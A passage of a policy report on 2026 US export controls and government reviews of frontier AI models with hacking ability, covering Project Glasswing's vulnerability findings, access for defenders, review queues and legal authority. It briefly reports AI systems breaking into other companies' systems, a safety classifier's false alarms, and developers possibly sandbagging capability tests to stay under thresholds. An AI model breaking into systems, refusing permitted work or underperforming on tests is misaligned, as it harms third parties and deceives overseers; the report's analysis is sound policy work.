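Project Glasswing began close to Deny by Default, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber resembles Manage Access. The June shutdown fits none of IAPS's three levels, because even the strictest would let some defenders keep access.

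The proposal largely lets developers choose which defenders get access to their models, which worries some people in the industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside skilled staff, data and infrastructure. A company that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away may lose business as well as protection, and published criteria would let it see why it was refused.

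### What Project Glasswing found

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. It considered the model's rate of false reports lower than that of human testers.

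The Hacker News reported that in October Anthropic raised the total to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found by partners between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500. It rated more than 33,000 of all these vulnerabilities as serious. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

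Outsiders cannot check these totals. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing what they found. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while almost none of the flaws had patches (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic had already explained that the industry normally keeps new vulnerabilities secret for 90 days so that attackers cannot use them. That was a good reason in June, but the 90 days for flaws found in April ended in July.

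Some evidence suggests that partners made repairs. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

### Few repairs in open-source software

Open-source projects provide better evidence, because Anthropic publishes a running count of what it reports to them. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the figures for May, and KIberblick those for November:

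| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Critics often give a much lower number of repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated that figure to a wider audience. KIberblick compared the two counts and found that 217 covers only the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed list. The count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. By this better measure, about seven of every eight reported flaws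 remain unrepaired.

The maintainers, many of them volunteers, are the main bottleneck. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes them as under more stress than ever, partly because AI tools were already sending them so many bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

Many of the reports also turn out to be less important than they look. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's and the maintainers' severity ratings for flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and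 had yet to assess the other nine.

Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2 per cent is consistent with this. Outside security firms checked only about 17 per cent of the findings, and the accuracy figure counts a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers do not want to fix it. Since October, Anthropic has also let projects opt in to receive unchecked reports, and it has sent nearly 5,000. Maintainers get the information sooner but have to sort it themselves.

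VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and KIberblick runs a small bug-finding service, so both have reasons to criticise Anthropic's approach. But KIberblick's repair rate is much higher than Anthropic's. It checks each finding and prepares proof before contacting the maintainers, who have fixed the bugs in 80 per cent of its 120 reports.

In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, which suggests that restricted access was not what made the difference. Those flaws may have been less serious, but Anthropic's explanation is that the businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs depend on volunteers and on reports passing between organisations. If so, money and staff for maintainers would do more for open-source security than earlier access to a stronger model.

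So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck has tracked 442 of these flaws that have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it knows of attacks using two of them. That is less than half of one per cent, well below the historical rate for known vulnerabilities. But many of the entries are only months old, and attackers may still exploit more of the flaws.

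### OpenAI's programme and NATO

OpenAI planned to admit far more people than Anthropic did at first, but the public knows less about what OpenAI's trusted users have achieved. The most detailed figures concern governments. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that NATO's core institutions had access to OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity models through the alliance's communications agency. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO staff built and used AI agents in an exercise the same month.

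The token count shows that NATO uses the models heavily, but not that its networks are safer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say what period the count covers.

The announcement also covered European and Ukrainian cyber agencies and gave examples of vulnerabilities found and fixed. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the AI-flagged issues they assessed. That is far better than curl's experience with Anthropic's reports, but it does not show that OpenAI's models are more accurate, because the reports went to different projects and people may have checked these reports more carefully before sending them.

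### Who waited or went without

CISA, the US cyber defence agency, got full access to Mythos Preview about nine weeks after Project Glasswing began, while JPMorganChase was a partner from the first day.

The delay seems to have come from the White House. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear instructions on how to get or use the model. A day later, officials were still discussing whether CISA should use it to scan other agencies' networks (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). By 17 June, CISA had had full access for about a week but still lacked clear guidance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By early July, it was reportedly using Mythos to check government code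 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

Even parts of the NSA, the agency that decides which models the executive order covers, lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

Foreign defenders had less certain access than American ones. Project Glasswing grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group. But after the June shutdown, Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so foreign partners went without it longer than the official 18 days.

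Small organisations and individuals mostly had to wait until Anthropic widened its verification programme. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. Anthropic says independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards can now apply for Defense Access. Red Team Access is open to organisations with a business or developer account. A freelance tester without one would therefore still face most of the blocks in Anthropic's October test.

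Many people who cannot join Glasswing still benefit from it. When a partner fixes a security flaw in a browser or an operating system, every hospital that installs the update becomes safer. But the partner will not check software the hospital wrote for itself, or notice a default password left on a scanner.

### What the shutdown cost users

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. The company described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure indicates how many people could have used it, but not how many did or what they lost.

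The research firm Forrester thought serious harm to large businesses was unlikely, because most had not had time to build Fable 5 into their products. This is an analyst's judgement, but it fits the dates of the model's release and suspension. In *Total Recall*, Forrester was more worried about the next suspension, which might affect a model that companies had relied on for months.

The best-documented complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The company claimed that each day of the shutdown sidelined its engineers and "erodes the company's ability to survive" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*). It also argued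 that it could never recover the competitive ground it was losing (Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, 2026, *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益*).

Legion did lose access, but its claim about survival is hard to accept without more evidence. The company had done business without Fable 5 until 9 June and could still use Anthropic's older models. Its competitors had lost Fable 5 too. A plaintiff asking a court to act quickly also has an incentive to describe the harm as severe.

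SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* claims the shutdown caused widespread disruption, but its only example is Legion. It also says Fable 5 returned after Anthropic introduced nationality checks, which do not appear in Anthropic's account. The article is more useful on how businesses saw the risk. Security executives told the magazine that companies should plan for losing an AI model as they would for losing a cloud provider. That planning costs money even if no government orders another shutdown.

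The order also gave customers more legal work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of their AI users. A company with an international team would have struggled to set up such checks quickly.

By a rough estimate, the controls delayed defenders' discovery of at most about 15,600 vulnerabilities. Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 in the 116 days from 7 April to the end of July, or about 1,100 a day, and the estimate assumes that all their work stopped for the two weeks before Mythos 5 began to return. The real number was probably much smaller, because the controls did not cover Mythos Preview. The effect on repairs was probably smaller still, at least in open-source projects, where maintainers already had more reports than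 they could handle.

### Government rules and company choices

Users often blamed the government or the company alone, but many of these harms involved both:

| Effect on users | Government's part | Company's part |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's false alarms at launch | Helped test the safeguards | Anthropic chose the wide margin |
| More false alarms from July | Imposed controls that prompted the change | Anthropic designed the new classifier |
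| Loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abroad | Required a licence for foreign users | Anthropic complied |
| Loss of both models for Americans | Gave no time to prepare | Anthropic could not check nationality |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Asked for the limit | OpenAI agreed |
| CISA's late access to Mythos Preview | White House gave no clear guidance | No known part |
| Small initial group of Glasswing partners | Reportedly resisted a later expansion | Anthropic chose the first partners |

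The shutdown for Americans is the hardest effect to attribute to a particular cause. A company that already knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving Americans, but few online services check nationality. A few weeks' notice might have let most American users keep their access, so a rule's timing can matter as much as its scope.

Anthropic then made its own plan to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after 7 July and charge for it through credits. After complaints, it extended the deadline to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Subscribers who could not afford the credits stood to lose access for longer than they had under the government's restriction.

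## How each approach affects developers, competition and allied countries

A developer can plan for most limits on a release if it knows what the government requires and how long the checks will take. In 2026, American developers often knew neither. This uncertainty probably helped companies with good contacts in Washington, and it alarmed foreign governments and businesses that rely on American models.

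### One release from start to finish

Developers already test their models for hacking ability, but a government review also requires them to hand the model over. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that CAISI could look for national security risks. Such a copy would be valuable to a thief, so the developer has to trust the government's security as well as its judgement.

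The developer then waits for a result, settles on its early customers and, after the release, deals with any flaws that people find:

| Stage | Narrow rule | Licence | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Published test, so the developer can check its own score | Whatever evidence officials want | Classified benchmark |
| Sharing the model | Only if it reaches the threshold | Every model that needs a licence, with its safeguards and a safety case | Voluntary |
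| Waiting | Up to a fixed deadline | Until officials agree | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Early customers | Anyone who meets published criteria | Officials can set conditions | Developer and officials choose together |
| Later findings | New review under the same test | Officials can withdraw the licence | No published procedure |

The narrow rule is easier on developers mainly because they can predict the outcome. A company whose model scores 40 against a threshold of 60 can set a launch date, while a company applying for a licence must wait for officials to approve it. But a licence may protect its holder, since officials who had approved a model would find it harder to call the release reckless later.

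American developers had neither advantage. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. Officials have since finished their framework, but Ramkumar reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) that companies and the White House might still disagree about which models it covers. Ramkumar's sources described the trigger as state-of-the-art performance on hacking benchmarks, which is narrower than the "national security risks" in Axios's account.

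Taking part in a review doesn't protect a developer from later action. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview before the June release, and the export letter still arrived three days after launch. Even so, Ramkumar reports that industry executives consider skipping the review risky. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperating may get faster results than going to court. Anthropic's talks ended the controls within 18 days, but that is only one case.

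### Four models in seven weeks

Google's autumn releases show how a review could delay a company that releases models quickly. Google announced the first of four new models on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and released the fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, 49 days later, on 18 November. If each model had needed a 30-day review and officials had handled them one at a time, the last review would have ended 120 days after the first began.

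The table assumes that the four models were ready at even intervals. The last column assumes that only the first and third models were better at hacking than their predecessors and that officials reviewed only those two.

| Model ready | Release, one review at a time | Release, parallel reviews | Release, only new hacking ability reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Day 16 | Day 60 | Day 46 | Day 16 |
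| Day 33 | Day 90 | Day 63 | Day 63 |
| Day 49 | Day 120 | Day 79 | Day 49 |
| **Average wait** | **About 50 days** | **30 days** | **15 days** |

A queue builds up whenever a review takes longer than the gap between models, which is about 16 days here. Running reviews in parallel would prevent the queue, but officials would need two teams for Google alone and five or six if three companies released models at this pace. That would be hard for CAISI on its small budget.

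Reviewing only models that add hacking ability prevents a queue, even with a single team, because the team finishes the first review before the next one has to start. The James Madison Institute supports a voluntary version of this approach, limited to models with "materially new capabilities". Every model would still need a quick test to see whether it qualified.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends choosing which developers to review instead of which models. The advocacy group reasons that a system's abilities come from its computing power and scaffolding (the software built around the model) as well as the model itself. Reviewing developers would catch one that made an old model much better at hacking by giving it new scaffolding. But if officials reviewed every model from a chosen developer, the queue would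 be as long as in the first version of the example. Inspecting the developer's testing and security at regular intervals would work better.

Google's actual wait was shorter than 30 days for Gemini 4 Carbon, the one model with clear dates. Google announced the model on 28 October and gave it first to selected cyber defenders. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Google wanted to collect feedback and improve the model's guardrails before a wider release. The model became generally available on 10 November, 13 days after the announcement, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 also lasted 13 days.

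Google also said it was taking part in the government's voluntary testing, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a page in TrustList's software directory. It is unclear how much of the 13 days was due to the government rather than Google's own plans. Reviews of that length would not have caused a queue, but a full 30-day wait from the announcement would have kept Carbon off general sale until 27 November, nine days after Google released Neon.

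A developer could avoid most of the delay by starting the review during its own final tests. The executive order allows this, but officials reportedly prefer to review a nearly finished model, which leaves less time for the review and the tests to overlap.

### Hidden abilities and unreported flaws

A threshold gives developers a reason to score just below it. A developer that ran the test itself could get a lower score without changing the model by using a simple scaffold and a small token budget. It could also delay testing until after launch. A rule could discourage both by fixing the test conditions, letting officials repeat the test without warning and treating any untested model as covered.

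Training a model to be worse at hacking reduces the danger that the rule is meant to limit. Moonshot says it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, although no American threshold applied to that model.

So far, companies have preferred to advertise high scores. According to TrustList, the results Google published for Carbon without guardrails include 88.2 per cent on the security benchmark SEC-bench Pro. Google was promoting the model for cyber defence, so a low score would have hurt its sales pitch. Companies might behave differently if a high score regularly meant a month's delay.

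Licensing creates a similar temptation because applicants can choose which test results to submit, even though they have no single number to stay below. A licensing law would therefore need to require applicants to submit every result, including those from failed tests and abandoned versions.

The June letter may also have discouraged people from reporting flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting on a jailbreak report from Amazon without formal testing or an agreed threshold. If one report can get a model taken off the market, its developer has less reason to look hard for jailbreaks and more reason to call them minor. A competitor also has a reason to report a flaw to officials before telling the developer, though there is no evidence that Amazon acted for that reason.

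Companies have kept disclosing serious incidents. Woodward and Rogoyski cite admissions by OpenAI in July and Meta in August that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI's admission is weak evidence of openness, though, because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend giving developers some protection from liability when they report incidents. Governments could also give a developer a fixed period to repair a flaw before restricting the model, unless the danger is immediate.

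### Foreign staff

The June letter cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from Mythos 5 for two weeks. Customers with international teams had a harder problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the rule could cover indirect use as well as logging in to Anthropic's service. A company might have built Fable 5 into a coding tool or sales platform, or have an AI agent that sent it requests automatically. If a foreign contractor used the tool, the company could be exporting the model unintentionally. The firm advised customers to trace every such connection and record when they cut it off.

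Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to state that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes the company did this to comply with the letter. Better records might let a developer keep serving Americans during another restriction. But every customer would have to reveal their nationality, and colleagues on the same project could end up with different tools.

Some people fear that such rules will drive foreign researchers away from American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in 2025 alone. The decline came before the June controls, so it shows that American companies were already struggling to attract foreign talent but can't be used to measure the letter's effect.

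Export controls depend on nationality, but a narrow rule or a licence does not have to. Officials worried about misuse could instead restrict a model to verified defenders or approved projects.

### Who gains

The American framework may put the leading developers at a disadvantage in one respect, because it places most of the burden on them. Critics of regulation usually expect it to help the largest companies. Ramkumar reported that the framework would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit their models. A company slightly behind the leaders could then launch without waiting.

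But the large companies also know more about the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A small developer whose model suddenly improved might not know whether officials expected to review it. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the coalition had asked Trump to publish the framework, arguing that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to explain how it reviews models.

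*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that giving the government early access can also help a developer win public contracts and keep competitors out. Being named a trusted partner could have similar commercial value. These incentives are plausible, but RUSI does not identify a contract that a company won this way.

Developers of open-weight models gain from their exemption. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe these models as a growing, cheaper alternative to the best closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of start-up founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their everyday work on open-weight models.

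The exemption may not last. In July, while technology companies publicly defended open models, OpenAI and Anthropic were raising concerns with policymakers about Chinese ones. Their security concerns may be sincere, but limits on cheap Chinese models would also protect their sales.

The risk analysis firm RANE predicts that American limits will slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A one-month delay is unlikely to have much effect, because American companies' lead over the best Chinese open-weight models is much longer than that. Losing customers' trust could matter more, because a business might choose a slightly weaker model if it were sure it could keep using it.

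Chinese models were already popular before the June controls, for reasons including price. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Qwen is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. Neither fact shows that customers left American companies because of the controls.

### Concentrated power and the case for a common rule

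The Stimson Center worries that restrictions leave control of AI with a few companies and US agencies. One of its examples is a restriction Anthropic imposed without a government order. Anthropic normally notified users when Fable 5 passed a request to an older model, but at launch it gave no notice if the request looked like an attempt at distillation. Researchers accused the company of hampering open-source work and misleading users. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June.

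Officials' power could do more damage to competition. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could block one company's model while approving a model from a rival, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. The center presents this abuse as hypothetical, but bases its concern on the administration's earlier fight with Anthropic. The Defense Department had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models.

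Officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI in June. Political hostility could explain the difference, but so could timing. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5 when officials objected, while OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6.

Supporters of regulation reply that a common rule would protect careful developers. Without one, a company that holds back a dangerous model can lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Something like this happened in the spring, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI soon put a model with similar hacking ability on general sale. It is unclear how much this cost Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in May.

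A common rule could also help companies resist pressure from officials. RUSI points out that without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate its terms alone. A company already in a dispute with the government is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request. If the standard were public, the company could at least show that it had met the same conditions as every other developer.

This argument supports a published rule more than a strict one. A licensing law that applied equally to every company would protect careful developers from being undercut by domestic competitors, but not by foreign ones. A narrow rule with a public threshold would do the same. The unpublished American framework offers little of this protection, because competitors cannot check whether officials apply the same conditions to all of them.

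### How allied governments responded

Allied governments had no warning of the June 2026 letter and no exemption from it, so it applied equally to users in Paris and Beijing. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued export rules for AI that gave 18 close allies preferential treatment, but the Trump administration rescinded them that May.

The reaction was strongest in France. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* described the suspension as the arrival of a long-discussed "kill switch" and urged Europe to reduce its technological dependence. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) found similar calls from politicians who agree on little else, including the French centrist Gabriel Attal and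 the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders.

Diplomacy achieved little at first. European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive.

In their paper on export controls and national AI capability, Woodward and Rogoyski examine what such countries can do. Their closest precedent is satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski expect unreliable access to AI models to cause similar duplication.

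They do not think most countries can copy Galileo's success with frontier models. Training clusters with 100,000 processors cost three to five billion dollars each, and training costs keep rising. A frontier cluster also draws at least 25 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. But a country can build servers to run existing models for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

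Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep a copy of an open-weight model on their own servers, and practise switching to it. In June, customers who reached Anthropic's models through different cloud companies lost access at the same time, so a second cloud provider would not have helped.

Falling back on open-weight models also has weaknesses. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, and Washington could press allies to stop using Chinese models. Running an open-weight model would still be much cheaper than building a frontier model, and a hospital's security team is better off with a weaker model than with none.

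The two researchers also want governments to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and continued access for allied defenders during any restriction. They acknowledge that they are generalising from a single episode, but argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI gave NATO access to its cyber models in November, so American companies were still expanding their work with allies. But in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that nobody outside the process knew whether the White House framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch.

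Much of the spending on national AI began before the controls. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit started investing in April. The European Commission announced a package of measures on technological independence around June, but it must have been preparing it for more than a few weeks. The controls may still have strengthened political support for these plans.

### What foreign customers have done

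European executives were disturbed to learn that a foreign government could remove a tool from their daily operations "with no warning and no appeal", as Fortune (2026) put it. Their buying habits seem to have changed less than their opinions. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most European businesses still choose an AI supplier on performance and price. The article relied on experts and company examples, and gave no purchasing figures from before and after June.

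Some large companies already use several AI suppliers. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones, and Renault buys from Google, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and others. This protects them if they lose one supplier, but it also helps them get good prices and choose a suitable model for each task, so it is not clear evidence that they are reacting to US policy.

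European companies have also resisted pressure to buy only European technology. SAP, Europe's largest software company, wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would directly affect only public purchasing. Zach Meyers, research director at the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, expects that foreign cloud companies could still supply the public sector in almost all cases if they showed their services protected European interests.

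## Legal authority and protection against arbitrary decisions

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026 because Congress had passed no law on who may release or use a frontier model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 mainly covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers a foreigner typing questions into a model that stays on a server. The answer matters to every American developer because the threat of similar restrictions gives weight to the government's "voluntary" requests.

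### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which concerns emerging and foundational technologies. Under the U.S. Code, several departments must first identify which of these technologies are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must include a public comment period. The Commerce Secretary then controls the identified technologies, and may impose interim controls by informing a company that it needs a licence.

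The Secretary can therefore act quickly once the departments have identified a technology, but the text does not clearly let him skip that step. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the identification process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass it. Officials could answer that interim controls exist for urgent cases, but the Act describes them as one way to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires that process. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, so there is little precedent.

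The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* that this section lets it require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The rule covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and countries under the strictest American controls, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS can notify one company privately, without asking for public comment.

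This ground makes the speed of the June action easier to defend, but not its scope. The regulation is about organisations such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, while the letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

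Officials could reply that a limit on a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account in Canada under a false name. This security argument is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any online service, and it leaves the words "specific exports" with little meaning.

BIS reviews licence applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for the GRU, but the same presumption would have applied if Anthropic had sought a licence to serve a hospital in France.

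### Exports that never leave the country

American law can treat sharing technology as an export even when the technology stays in the country. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a French engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France, called a deemed export. The rule does not apply when the recipient is an American citizen or lawful permanent resident.

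Lutnick's letter expressly covered deemed exports, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times, so Anthropic's own foreign staff needed a licence. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could keep out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the flaw that worried the government.

The rule applies only if someone receives controlled technology, which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Anthropic's models were necessary. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates to at least 1996.

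### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control. They fit export law to different degrees:

| Target of the control | Fit with export law | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because a company can send the file abroad or show it to a foreign employee | Mainly foreign staff, since customers never receive the weights |
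| Dangerous answers | Arguable, because an answer may contain information needed for a cyberattack | Foreign customers who ask for such help |
| All use of the model | Poor, because customers use the software without receiving a copy | Every foreign customer |

The government's past position is the main obstacle to controlling all use. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry rely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The opinions do not bind the courts, and an agency can change its interpretation. But Lutnick's letter reversed a long-standing position without public explanation, and the department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision,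 judges have also had to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

The government's best argument is that the old opinions cover only remote use that transfers no technology, whereas a model's answer may transfer some. The law firm Freshfields makes a similar point about rented computing power in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), warning that remote access to controlled technology can be an export. Someone abroad who gets a working exploit from Fable 5 has received more than computing time, although a corrected spreadsheet would contain nothing that export law controls.

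This argument supports a limit on dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, officials would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review said it was unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. In Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, former Commerce Department adviser Alasdair Phillips-Robins called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

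### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they are not allowed to buy. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate, and the current one was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July. Freshfields thought Congress might add it to the annual defence bill.

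The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. That could cover using a chatbot, if the model itself is an item under American export law. BIS would then have to write regulations specifying which items and countries to control.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks this power today. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the office of Sen. Dave McCormick, says only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, also describes the bill as a clarification, and criticises the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure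 too narrowly. If the Senate's definition covers rented computers but not finished AI services, the bill could become law without settling the dispute over Anthropic's models.

### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had taken a legally easier approach by putting the weights of some advanced models on the export control list. It would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers, but developers would have had a published rule about sending weights abroad.

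Sources disagree about how the rule ended. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports instead that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". In June 2026 Mayer Brown still described the government's position as a policy of non-enforcement. The department therefore seems to have stopped applying the rule without having formally repealed it by then.

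The administration set aside the only public export rule for AI models, then restricted two models by private letter a year later. Just Security suggests the department may have no alternative to such letters unless the government is willing to write broader safety rules.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

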